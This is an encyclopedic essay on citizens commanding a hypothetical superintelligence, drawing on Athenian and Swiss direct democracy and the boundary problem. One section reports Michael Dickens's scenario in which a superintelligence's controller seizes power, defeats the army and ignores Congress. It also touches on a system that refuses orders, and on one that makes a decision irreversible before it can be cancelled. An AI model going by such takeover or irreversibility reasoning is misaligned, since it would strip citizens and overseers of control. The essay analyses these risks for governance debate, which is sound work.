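# Direct popular command of a superintelligence

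## What it would mean for citizens to command a superintelligence

Direct popular command of a superintelligence is a hypothetical form of government in which citizens decide what the superintelligence does, by voting or some substitute for it, with no parliament or company board in between. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, and it follows instructions, whoever gives those instructions will be its principal, and under popular command that would be the citizens as a whole.

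Citizens could give a superintelligence orders or standing instructions. An order tells the system to carry out one particular act, such as building a sea wall at a named harbour. A standing instruction is a general rule or goal that the system follows until citizens change it, such as keeping every coastal town safe from a once-in-a-century flood. Citizens know roughly what will happen after they give an order, but a standing instruction leaves the system to work out thousands of separate acts. They might have rejected some of those acts, like moving a town inland, if they had voted on them separately.

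All of this assumes that the system reliably obeys. Whether anyone can build such a system is an unsolved question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that nobody can yet decide what values the most advanced AIs will have, because nobody has worked out how to specify them. The assumption is still worth granting for the sake of argument, because most of the political difficulties remain when somebody must still tell a perfectly obedient machine what to do.

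### Three meanings of "democratic AI"

People use the phrase "democratic AI" for at least three arrangements. One is wide access, in which many people have their own capable AI and use it for their own ends, without voting on anything. Another is an elected government controlling a powerful AI, where citizens influence the AI only by choosing the officials. The third is popular command, in which citizens themselves give the AI instructions.

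When companies talk about "democratizing AI", they usually mean giving more people access to it. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that in Silicon Valley the phrase tends to mean making the technology cheaper or, at best, matching models to their users' values.

Kokotajlo doubts that the most important AI systems will be widely available. Huge data centres and training runs bring large returns to scale, so without international coordination he expects one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counts these as roughly ten minds deciding almost everything. If he is right, giving every citizen a personal assistant would do little to spread power, and the more important question is who instructs those ten minds.

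### From the electorate to the review

Suppose the proposal is to dam a river and irrigate a dry plain. Someone must first decide who can vote, including whether farmers downstream get a vote if they live across a border. An agenda setter then picks the questions, their order and their wording. This gives the agenda setter power before anyone votes, because "Should the system irrigate the plain?" and "Should the system dam the river?" describe the same project but would probably get different answers. Next, people form opinions by reading, arguing with neighbours and very likely asking the superintelligence what the dam would do, since nothing else could model the river as well. Then they vote, or an assembly or an algorithm takes the place of the vote.

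Suppose 54% of citizens favour building a dam. Someone must then write an instruction that specifies how high the dam will be, how much water must still reach the sea and whom to compensate for lost land. The system carries out the instruction, and at every step it makes small choices that the text does not cover. Citizens then compare the result with what they meant and decide whether to correct it. This review seems to be the weakest step in the example, because most of the evidence about the river would come from the system that built the dam, and nobody can quickly give a flooded valley back to the people who farmed it.

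Proposals for popular command differ mostly at the voting stage, and there are four main schemes. In a mass vote, every eligible citizen votes on the instruction itself, as in a referendum. Every vote has the same formal weight, and each citizen needs a view on every question that comes up.

In liquid democracy, a citizen either votes directly or passes the vote to another person, who may pass it on again. This lets people delegate questions they have no time for, but a popular delegate can end up casting a great many votes.

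A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, picked by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and then decide or make recommendations. The few who serve can study a question properly, but nobody else gets a vote on it.

The remaining scheme uses an aggregator, a system that combines many people's stated views into one instruction or text. Nobody has to accept or reject somebody else's wording, but whoever builds the aggregator gains influence over the result.

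### When nobody can refuse an order

Today, a state's leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. Officials can stall, soldiers can refuse, and courts can suspend an order while they review it. In October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. The next official in line dismissed him, but the refusals caused such an outcry that the House of Representatives opened an impeachment inquiry, and Nixon resigned the following August.

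An obedient superintelligence would carry out orders without those people. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Michael Dickens describes a case in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president can send the army to capture the data centres, but the system can defeat the army. Congress can pass a law demanding that DARPA hand over control, but DARPA can ignore it. Dickens concludes that liberal democracy would then last only as long as whoever controls the system allowed it to, and that it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first.

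One of the readers who disagreed with the essay thought DARPA's staff would give the system to the government, and pointed out that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the country. But the bomb is a weak precedent, because using one took air crews, ground crews and a chain of officers, and a bomb cannot collect taxes or police a city. A superintelligence could plausibly do both without anyone's help.

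The same reasoning applies when the public gives the commands. If 51% of voters chose something rash or cruel, a superintelligence would carry it out promptly and competently, with no officials to delay or mishandle it. Such friction also blocks good decisions, and many people would be glad to lose it. But it has been the last safeguard when the formal ones failed, and popular command would need another safeguard in its place.

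Dickens considers one candidate, a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy by refusing any order that violates people's civil liberties. He finds it conceivable but thinks it has drawbacks. To be useful, the system would have to refuse such orders from everyone, including people who might later want to fix a mistake in its design. He expects that a permanent directive to protect democracy would have severe unintended consequences by default. A small group would also still have decided how to train the system.

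### The case for and the case against

The simplest argument for popular command is equality. If a few systems direct the factories, the armies and much of what people read, everyone lives with the results, and it is hard to say why one person's instructions should count for more than another's. A related argument is consent. People cannot leave a superintelligence that runs the economy the way a customer can leave a company, so any legitimacy it has must come from their having had a say. A third argument is safety, because a small group would find it harder to seize command from millions of people than from ten. The safety argument holds only if the votes are binding. If a handful of engineers can alter the count or retrain the system, they command it, even if the constitution gives that power to citizens.

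A different kind of argument holds that many people together judge well. The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore made it at length in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013), drawing on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page on diversity in groups. People who think differently get stuck at different points, so a varied group can sometimes solve a problem that a group of similar experts cannot. For numerical estimates there is an exact identity. If θ is the true value, sᵢ the guess of person i and s̄ the average of the n guesses, then

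$$(\bar{s}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. Suppose the dam will really cost 100 million and four citizens guess 70, 90, 120 and 140 million. Their average guess is 105 million, which has a squared error of 25, while the individual squared errors average 750 and the variance is 725. The crowd beats even its best member in this example, but the identity guarantees only that it does at least as well as its members do on average. The identity also assumes that the question has a right answer, as the cost of the dam does. There may be no right answer to whether the dam is worth giving up a valley.

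Landemore has since applied her confidence in ordinary citizens to AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly, independent of the labs and of national governments, to help slow the race between AI developers. They think most developers would prefer a shared slowdown and keep racing only because they do not trust the others to hold back. In their view, a slowdown needs a witness that every side finds credible, and evaluators whom the labs hire, working to risk thresholds the labs define, cannot be that witness for a rival. The proposal would give citizens, rather than officials, a direct part in deciding how fast companies may build AI, but it would not give them command of the finished system.

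The oldest objection is that voters do not know enough. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so few people have much reason to study the question. The standard reply goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each voter is right 55% of the time and voters err independently, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong. The argument also fails when voters share errors. A million voters who got the same false belief from one source provide about as much information as one voter, and under popular command the obvious common source is the superintelligence.

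Majorities can also use their votes against people they dislike, and a superintelligence that never refuses makes this worse. Referendums are also slow. They take weeks or months to organise, while a superintelligence might face thousands of consequential choices in an afternoon. The natural solution is for citizens to give standing instructions and let the system act within them, but this leaves more of the interpreting to the system. How much citizens would decide under such instructions depends on how closely they can check the system's interpretation.

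### Who decides now, and who proposes what

At present the companies decide. In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei answered "No one," Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025). According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and he called for more regulation.

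Amodei would eventually have some form of representative government take the companies' place. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model to behave, but said he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September, in an exchange Lovely quotes, a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. Amodei first said yes, to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he said would take years. Lovely compares this with Amodei's forecast that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates hold, the AI could arrive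 before the body meant to govern it.

In November 2026, Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender authority to AI and wrote that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He added that efficiency would never justify giving up self-determination. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), reports that he said in the same post that society, governments, companies and individuals should share the decisions, with no single body in charge. Altman told the UN Security Council that powerful AI should stay under human control and international oversight, but the term "human control" does not specify which humans would be in control.

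Lovely objects that all of this comes too late. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all, and he believes no public would vote for a general replacement for its own labour. Popular command doesn't address this objection, since it begins only once the system exists.

Kokotajlo comes closest to endorsing direct popular command. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with him as lead author, has two endings. In the more hopeful one, a small oversight committee of government officials and company executives ends up in control of the superintelligence. He does not recommend that path. In the interview with Rodriguez, he said that once developers can specify an AI's values, the choice may by default fall to somewhere between one and a hundred people, which he called terrifying. He would rather have a governance structure in which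 everyone gets a vote on the values. He imagines broad results, with certain rights for all humans and a share of the profits for each. These are standing instructions, and he did not suggest that the public should vote on individual orders. He puts the odds of humanity reaching the better future he has in mind at roughly 25–30%.

Even modest attempts to share power have gone badly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley reprints an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, about an external ethics board that Google spent two years preparing. The board had nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whose past remarks about gay and transgender people set off a campaign against the board. Half the members had left within about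 a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost interest in a plan to spin DeepMind out as a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affect. The interviewer concluded that sharing real power with the world's public would bring in views far more offensive to Google's staff than those of the Heritage president.

Masley would prefer that the majority not set an AI's values. He separates pluralist democracy, which gives people with different beliefs a share of control and some vetoes, from "homogenizing" democracy, which finds out what the majority believes and makes everyone live by it. He notes that an AI that matched the median American would be unsure about evolution. Dickens is also wary of majority control, for different reasons. He thinks the ability to vote matters much less than individual liberties and property rights, and that locking in liberal democracy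 could shut out a better system that nobody has thought of yet.

Masley, however, is writing about today's chatbots, which are private products that people can choose between. Somebody who dislikes one model's opinions can switch to another. With one superintelligence, or ten, people would mostly lose that choice. Majority control would then be more dangerous than he describes, but leaving the values alone would no longer be an option, because someone will have set them.

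## How direct rule worked in Athens and Switzerland

Most evidence on how citizens govern by voting on measures themselves comes from Athens and Switzerland. Athenian citizens ran their city this way for most of the period from 508 to 322 BC, deciding on wars, treaties and public spending at open-air meetings. The Swiss have held national votes since 1848, alongside an elected parliament that writes most of their laws. In both places citizens relied on others to carry out their decisions.

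### How a decision passed in Athens

Most business began in the Council of 500. Each year, a lottery picked fifty men from each of the city's ten tribes to serve for one year, and nobody could serve more than twice. The Council set the Assembly's agenda and sent each item on either as an open question or with a draft decree. According to Canevaro (2019), in *Were 4th century nomothetai selected by lot?*, the Council fully drafted around half of the decrees of the fourth century, and the Assembly passed them quickly without debate. So even in Athens the agenda setter in effect made around half the decisions, though its members were randomly chosen citizens who served only briefly.

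In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, the historian Josiah Ober argues that such institutions made Athens better informed because they pooled what citizens knew and made individuals more sophisticated while preserving their different perspectives. This is the idea Landemore took from Hong and Page, applied to a real city.

Any male citizen over twenty could attend the Athenian Assembly, speak and vote by raising his hand. The Danish historian Mogens Herman Hansen worked out how many attended in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?* (1976). Three fourth-century laws required at least 6,000 voters for grants of citizenship, laws aimed at a named person, and permission to ask for relief from a public debt or a loss of civic rights. The Athenians made these decisions by ballot, probably because a show of hands could not prove the quorum. If 4,000 men voted for a proposal and 1,000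 against, 1,000 of the supporters could have raised their hands again with the opponents, making 5,000 voters look like 6,000.

Athenians granted citizenship several times a year, often at ordinary meetings, and each grant needed a quorum of 6,000. Hansen therefore concludes that 6,000 was a normal attendance, whereas earlier historians had put it at 2,000 to 3,000. The Assembly met on a hill called the Pnyx, which, at 0.4 square metres a person, could hold at most about 6,000 people in the fifth century and 13,400 after a rebuilding around 330 BC. World History Encyclopedia puts the number of male citizens at between 30,000 and 60,000, depending on the period, so an Assembly of 6,000 was between a tenth and a fifth of them.

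A citizen who thought a decree unlawful could prosecute the man who had proposed it, in a procedure called *graphe paranomon*. The case went to the people's court, where a jury of at least 500 could annul the decree and fine the proposer. Citizens who had merely voted for the decree faced no penalty.

Several hundred jurors could overrule an Assembly of thousands. *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens* (Hansen, 2010) gives five reasons for sending the second hearing to a court. Jurors had to be at least thirty, which excluded about a third of the men who could attend the Assembly. They swore an oath, which Assembly voters did not. They spent a whole day on one case and heard prepared speeches from both sides, while the Assembly hurried through an agenda. They voted by secret ballot, so neighbours could not intimidate them. And a jury cost far less than a second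 Assembly, since the city paid people to attend both.

Hansen and Ober disagree about whether this court acted as the Athenian people. Ober thinks that the Assembly, the Council and the courts could each stand for the whole people, so a prosecution let the people reconsider their own decision from a distance. Hansen replies that Athenian speeches and inscriptions use *demos*, the word for the people, for the Assembly but never for the court, and that fourth-century speakers called the jurors supreme. He admits he is in a minority, and quotes a colleague's remark that nearly every later scholar has rejected his conclusions but hardly any agree on why. On Ober's view the people checked themselves, whereas on Hansen's a smaller, older and sworn body checked them, which is a rather different model for popular command of a superintelligence. Hansen also warns against overstating the court's importance,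 because few decrees ever reached it and the Assembly kept its power over war and peace.

After a defeat by Sparta and a short oligarchy, the Athenians restored their democracy in 403 BC and began to separate laws from decrees. A decree dealt with a particular matter, while a law was general and permanent, and no decree could override it. The distinction is close to the one between an order and a standing instruction. The Assembly still passed decrees and could open the question of changing a law, but panels of sworn lawmakers, the *nomothetai*, then heard the arguments for the old law and the new one and decided. This made it harder to change a general rule than to order a single act. The panels are usually said to have been picked by lottery from the city's 6,000 jurors, although some historians, including Canevaro, question that.

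### Mytilene, Sicily and Arginusae

All three of the Assembly's most famous decisions date from before those reforms, during the long war with Sparta.

In 427 BC Athens put down a revolt in Mytilene, an allied city on the island of Lesbos. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, writes that the Athenians angrily voted to kill every adult man there and enslave the women and children. They sent a ship with the order to Paches, their general on the island. By the next day many regretted the decision. Envoys from Mytilene and their Athenian friends asked the authorities to hold a second vote, and the authorities agreed because they could see that most citizens wanted to vote again.

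Cleon, whose motion had passed at the first meeting, told the second that a democracy which kept changing its mind could not run an empire. Diodotus, who had opposed him the day before, replied that haste and anger were obstacles to good judgement. Without asking for mercy, he argued that killing the common people of Mytilene, who had surrendered the city once they were armed, would teach the common people everywhere to side with the rebels. Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands.

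The first ship was about a day and a night ahead. The envoys gave the second crew wine and barley meal and promised a large reward, and the men ate at the oars and slept in turns. According to Thucydides, the crew of the first ship were in no hurry to deliver such a horrible order. Paches had just read the order and was about to carry it out when the second ship arrived. On another motion of Cleon's, the Athenians still executed a little more than a thousand men whom they considered the leaders of the revolt.

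Athens began the Sicilian expedition on bad information. In 415 BC the Sicilian city of Egesta asked Athens for help against a neighbour and promised to pay for the war. The Assembly sent envoys to check that the money existed. They came back with a month's pay for sixty ships and a report that Thucydides calls "as attractive as it was untrue". The Assembly voted to send sixty ships, although most voters did not know how large Sicily was or how many people lived there.

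A second meeting followed five days later to settle the equipment. Nicias, one of the generals, argued against going at all and urged the presiding officer to hold the vote again, even if that broke the law. When this failed, he tried to frighten the voters by describing the enormous force they would need. They decided that such a large force would make the expedition safe, and gave the generals full powers to raise it. The few who still had doubts did not vote against it for fear of looking unpatriotic.

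Unlike the order to Mytilene, this decision took two years to do its damage, and the Assembly could have recalled the fleet at any time. In the winter of 414 Nicias wrote to ask the Assembly either to recall the fleet or to send a second force as large as the first, and it sent the second force. The next year, with the siege of Syracuse failing, Nicias refused to leave without a vote from Athens. According to Thucydides, he argued that the Athenians would never approve of a retreat they had not voted for. The Syracusans and their allies then destroyed both forces. Thucydides writes that when the news reached Athens, people turned on the politicians who had supported the expedition, "just as if they had not themselves voted it". Diodotus had complained in the Mytilene debate that only the speakers, not their listeners, were held accountable.

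In 406 BC an Athenian fleet won a battle near the Arginusae islands, but a storm kept it from rescuing the crews of its wrecked ships. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, the generals blamed the storm for the failed rescue and had nearly persuaded the Assembly when it grew too dark to count hands. Xenophon says the generals' enemies used a family festival before the next meeting to recruit men to pose as mourning relatives, and bribed a councillor, Callixeinus, to accuse the generals. Xenophon was unsympathetic to the democracy, so his story may be slanted. The Council then brought in a motion, which Callixeinus had drafted, to judge all the generals in a single vote, with death as the penalty.

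Several citizens began to prosecute Callixeinus under the *graphe paranomon*, the Athenian procedure for challenging unlawful proposals. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. Somebody moved that these citizens should face the same vote as the generals, and they dropped the prosecution. Some of the presiding officers refused to put Callixeinus's motion to a vote until the crowd threatened them too. After that, only the philosopher Socrates still refused. According to Xenophon, the Assembly first voted to try each general separately, but a man objected and a second vote reversed the decision. The Athenians condemned eight generals and executed the six who were in the city. Not long afterwards they regretted it and voted to prosecute the people who had misled them.

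The Athenians voted twice in all three cases, so the second vote alone does not explain why Mytilene was spared. By the second vote on Mytilene, the voters had calmed down and a speaker could oppose the majority without fear. When they voted again on the Sicilian expedition, they still relied on a false report, and doubters were afraid to raise their hands. The delay before the generals' trial after Arginusae gave the generals' enemies time to stir up the crowd, and anyone who cited the law risked dying with the accused. Hansen cites both Sicily and Arginusae as examples of how voting by show of hands exposed people to pressure, which the secret ballot in the courts was meant to prevent.

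Even so, the better decision on Mytilene would have come too late if the first order had arrived quickly. The men of Mytilene survived because that order had to cross the Aegean in a ship whose crew were reluctant to deliver it. A superintelligence could carry out such an order within minutes of the count. Citizens who wanted the same chance to reconsider would have to write a delay into the rules and prevent the system from using that time to prepare the act so thoroughly that cancelling it became impractical.

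### How the Swiss vote

Swiss citizens vote on national questions up to four times a year, usually on several proposals at once. Some votes are compulsory, above all those on changes to the constitution. Citizens can force other votes by collecting signatures, either to challenge a law parliament has just passed or to propose a constitutional amendment. The totals in the table come from the Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024), and the signature rules come from Le News' *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (2025).

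| Type of vote | What brings it about | Majority needed | Held, 1848 to March 2024 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | Parliament changes the constitution or joins certain international bodies | Voters and cantons | 226 | 75% |
| Optional referendum | 50,000 signatures within 100 days against a new law | Voters | 209 | 58% |
| Popular initiative | 100,000 signatures within 18 months for a constitutional amendment | Voters and cantons | 231 | 11% |

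By February 2025 the totals had reached 215 optional referendums and 236 initiatives, with the shares accepted unchanged, Le News reports. The Swiss have held national ballots on 330 occasions since 1848, according to the Swiss government's *Past votes*. Half of the 666 proposals in the table have come since 1985, a rate of eight or nine a year.

Fewer than one Swiss initiative a year reached the ballot before 1970, and more than four a year have done so since 2000. One reason for the increase is that the required signatures have become easier to collect. An initiative needed 50,000 signatures in 1891, or 8% of the electorate, and needs 100,000 today, or about 2%, according to Le News' *Chart of the week the rising number of popular initiatives in Switzerland* (2022).

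The 11% success rate understates the influence of initiatives. Parliament and the government can answer an initiative with a counter-proposal, as an alternative on the same ballot or as an ordinary law, and sponsors sometimes withdraw their initiative after getting part of what they wanted. Some successful initiatives targeted minorities. One banned the building of minarets in 2009. The first to succeed, in 1893, outlawed Jewish ritual slaughter by banning the slaughter of animals without stunning. It won 60.11% of the vote on a turnout of 49.18%, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums.

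A constitutional change also needs a majority of the cantons, the country's 26 states. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so a proposal must win at least 12 of the 23 votes. In November 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for harm they caused abroad won 50.7% of the popular vote but failed because it won only 8.5 cantonal votes, as the Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* records. The rule stops a few large cities from rewriting the constitution, but in the cantonal count it gives a voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, roughly forty times the weight of a voter in Zurich.

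Turnout averaged 49.7% over the five years to March 2024, according to the Federal Statistical Office, slightly above the 46.7% in the 2023 parliamentary election. The average for the five years to 2019 was 45.2%, according to the office's *Politics* (2020). At 49.7% turnout, a quarter of the electorate is enough for a majority of the votes.

The half who vote, however, changes from ballot to ballot. The political scientist Uwe Serdült used voting registers from the city of St. Gallen to track individual citizens across a series of ballots between 2010 and 2012, and found that roughly three-quarters voted at least once. Many Swiss citizens evidently choose which questions to vote on, which may be the only way people with jobs can cope with eight or nine national proposals a year plus the local ones. The data come from one city, so it is unclear how far this holds elsewhere.

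### Effects on spending and satisfaction

Cantons differ in how much they let citizens decide, so researchers can compare them. In a 2003 paper covering 1980 to 1998, Lars Feld and John Matsusaka compared public spending in cantons that had to hold a referendum on any new spending project above a certain size with spending in cantons that did not. After allowing for income, population and other differences, they estimated that the requirement cut spending by 19% in the median canton.

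Thrifty voters might both demand such referendums and elect thrifty governments. To try to account for this, Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann (2011) used records from 1890 to 2000 to compare each canton with itself before and after its rules changed. They still found that compulsory budget referendums reduced spending, by between 13% and 19% in their main estimates. The result seems fairly solid for Swiss cantons, but it doesn't show that direct votes always reduce government spending. Matsusaka found that American states with popular initiatives spent less than other states between 1960 and 1990, but more in the first half of the twentieth century. He argues that the votes move spending towards what the typical voter wants, which may be more or less than politicians would choose.

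The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) combined a survey of more than 6,000 Swiss residents with a six-point index of each canton's direct democratic rights. Each extra point on the index went with a rise of nearly three percentage points in the share of people who said they were very satisfied with their lives. The link was weaker among foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote. Frey and Stutzer took this as a sign that people value having a say, apart from the results.

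German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French-speaking ones, but they also differ in many other ways. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) used another survey, controlled for language and religion, and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction. With only 26 cantons, it is hard to separate the effect of voting rights from that of culture, so the happiness finding should probably count for little in an argument for popular command.

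### Officials, scale and exclusion

A Swiss initiative takes years to get from the first signature to a vote, and if it passes, parliament usually has to write a law to put it into effect. In 2014, 50.3% of voters accepted an initiative to limit immigration with annual quotas, which would have broken an agreement with the European Union on free movement. The law that parliament passed in 2016 contained no quotas. It mainly required employers in occupations with high unemployment to tell local jobseekers about vacancies first, which infuriated the initiative's sponsors. In September 2020, voters rejected another initiative to end free movement itself, with 38.3% in favor, according to the Federal Statistical Office.

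A superintelligence that followed the 2014 text exactly would have imposed the quotas and probably lost the agreement before voters had said which of the two they cared about more. The politicians' evasion gave voters time to work that out. But it also meant that parliament had ignored the plain words of a lawful vote, and a citizen who had voted for quotas could reasonably ask who was in command. An obedient superintelligence would remove the reason for that complaint, but it would also remove the protection that the delay provided. The Swiss could keep some of that protection by holding a second vote on the detailed instruction, once everyone could see what the country would lose by it.

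Scale is another difficulty. Six thousand Athenians could hear the same speech, and many of them had served on the Council or a jury. Switzerland has about 5.5 million voters, and they leave much of their schooling, policing and taxation to cantons and communes. If one canton adopts a bad policy, voters can compare its results with those of the other 25. The spending studies relied on the same kind of comparison. If a single superintelligence acted on one national or global instruction, citizens would have nothing to compare the results with and would find it harder to notice a mistake.

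Both systems also left out many of the people they governed. Athens excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. Swiss women could not vote in federal ballots until 1971, and more than a quarter of the people living in Switzerland today are foreigners without a federal vote. The Athenians also made decisions about people in other cities. They held two meetings to decide whether the men of Mytilene would live, and Mytilene's envoys could plead with the voters but could not vote themselves.

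## Who belongs to the electorate

Perhaps the men of Mytilene should have had a vote, since they had more at stake than any Athenian. But the Athenians could not have settled that question by voting, because they would first have had to decide whether the Mytilenians could vote on it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected it.

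### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Take the dam again, on a river that flows on into another country. The difficulty arises in steps:

1. Before anyone votes on the dam, someone must fix the electorate, which could be the upstream country alone or both countries together.
2. If people want to choose between those two electorates by voting, they need an electorate for that vote. The upstream country alone would probably keep the decision to itself, while the two together might share it.
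3. If they vote on who takes part in that second vote, they need an electorate for a third, and so on without end.

Someone therefore has to choose the electorate without a vote. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot decide who belongs to the group, because it is a method groups use once they exist. Sarah Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, replies that democracy is also a set of values, above all equality, and that those values can help identify the rightful voters even though a vote cannot.

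The problem also comes up in practice. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where it was unclear which constituency could settle the conflict democratically. Negotiators chose two electorates, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, and both approved the peace agreement in separate referendums on the same day in 1998.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people should decide for itself who belongs to the electorate, even if it excluded women or a race. Outsiders might disapprove, he wrote, but they had no grounds for calling the result undemocratic. Robert Dahl answered that, by this standard, Britain was a democracy in the late eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote.

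### How Swiss men voted on women's suffrage

Switzerland came close to testing Schumpeter's view. In February 1959, about 67% of the Swiss men who voted opposed giving women the federal vote. In February 1971, about 66% supported it. Women, who had the most at stake, could not vote in either referendum.

Some of the pressure for the second vote came from abroad. In 1968 the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage. Women's associations protested and the Council of Europe refused the exception, according to Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*. Women had also tried the courts in 1956, when 1,414 of them from French-speaking Switzerland complained that officials had kept them off the electoral register. The Federal Supreme Court rejected their case and left any change to the democratic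 process, in which only men could vote.

The 1971 amendment let each canton keep its own rules for cantonal votes. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, voters still met in an open-air assembly and raised their hands. Only 28.7% of men there had supported the amendment, according to Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017). Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhoden women celebrate 25 years of the vote* reports that the men refused women the cantonal vote in 1973, 1982 and April 1990. Before the third refusal, a resident, Theresia Rohner, had gone to the Federal Supreme Court, which waited to give the men a chance to change their minds. In the 1990 vote, the men took 28 seconds to say no, according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation. About a hundred women and men then took the canton to court.

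On 27 November 1990 the court overruled the canton. It held that "citizens" in the cantonal constitution had to include women, because Switzerland had adopted an equal rights amendment in 1981 and the canton had had nine years to comply. About 4,500 women gained the vote, according to TIME's *Into the 20th Century*.

The national electorate that voted on the 1981 amendment already included women, among them the women of Appenzell. So a larger electorate, acting through a court, corrected a smaller one. If a country owned a superintelligence, there would be no larger electorate to correct its voters, and no court could make them comply. The system would obey the existing voters, who would also decide whether anyone else could vote.

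### Who has a claim to vote

One answer to the boundary problem is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is appealing in the case of the dam, because the farmers downstream could lose their water. But nobody can know in advance exactly whom a decision will affect, because that depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin avoided this circularity by including "anyone who might possibly be affected by any possible outcome" of any possible question (quoted in Song). He accepted that this gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

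Jonas Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds Goodin's version implausible and proposes a narrower one. The electorate would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to make. Most of the world would then have no vote in a small country like Luxembourg. But if Luxembourg owned a superintelligence, it would have the capacity to do almost anything to almost anyone, and only the limits on its legal authority would keep the electorate small.

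A second answer gives the vote to everyone subject to a state's coercion. Arash Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) starts from personal autonomy. Coercion puts one person under another's will, so democrats believe that people under a state's coercive power must have a real chance to help decide how the state uses it. Border controls coerce foreigners with fences, police dogs and deportation, so foreigners must have a part in deciding who controls a border, even if they then agree to leave the matter to the citizens. Abizadeh avoids the regress by denying that "the people" exist as a body before politics begins. In his view, the duty to justify power extends to everyone under that power, which makes the electorate unbounded in principle.

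David Miller objects that keeping someone out of one country is not coercion, since the person can still go elsewhere. Even if he is right about borders, states also threaten foreigners with prosecution or war. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue that the best way to repair the all-subjected principle is to treat it as part of the all-affected principle.

Song would keep the electorates that states already have. She argues that states protect the rights on which political equality depends, that their citizens trust one another enough to compromise and share wealth, and that their representatives know whom they answer to. She also thinks that if every decision had its own electorate, people would spend most of their political effort deciding who should have a say. She does not defend every existing exclusion, and would let some resident foreigners vote. Miller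 (2020) adds in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that deciding who belongs to an electorate also requires settling where and to whom its decisions apply, and which issues it may decide.

Harry Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, would instead give people power in proportion to their stakes. Equal votes are then the special case in which stakes are roughly equal. They prove a small theorem in support. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$ fares under option $x$, and let $f$ be a rising curve that flattens out, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s vote has the weight

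$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted votes for $x$ minus the weighted votes for $y$ come to

$$\sum_i \left[f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\right]$$

This is positive exactly when $x$ produces the larger total of $f$, so the weighted majority always picks the option that does more good by that measure. But calculating the weights requires knowing how each person would fare under both options, and anyone who knew that could work out the winner without a vote. With billions of voters, only the superintelligence could plausibly do the calculation, so the system meant to obey the voters would decide how much each vote counted.

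People could report their own stakes, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate them. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a scheme from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that limits this. Everyone gets the same amount of voting power to divide among many decisions, so a person who exaggerates their stake in one has less left for the others.

### When one country owns the system

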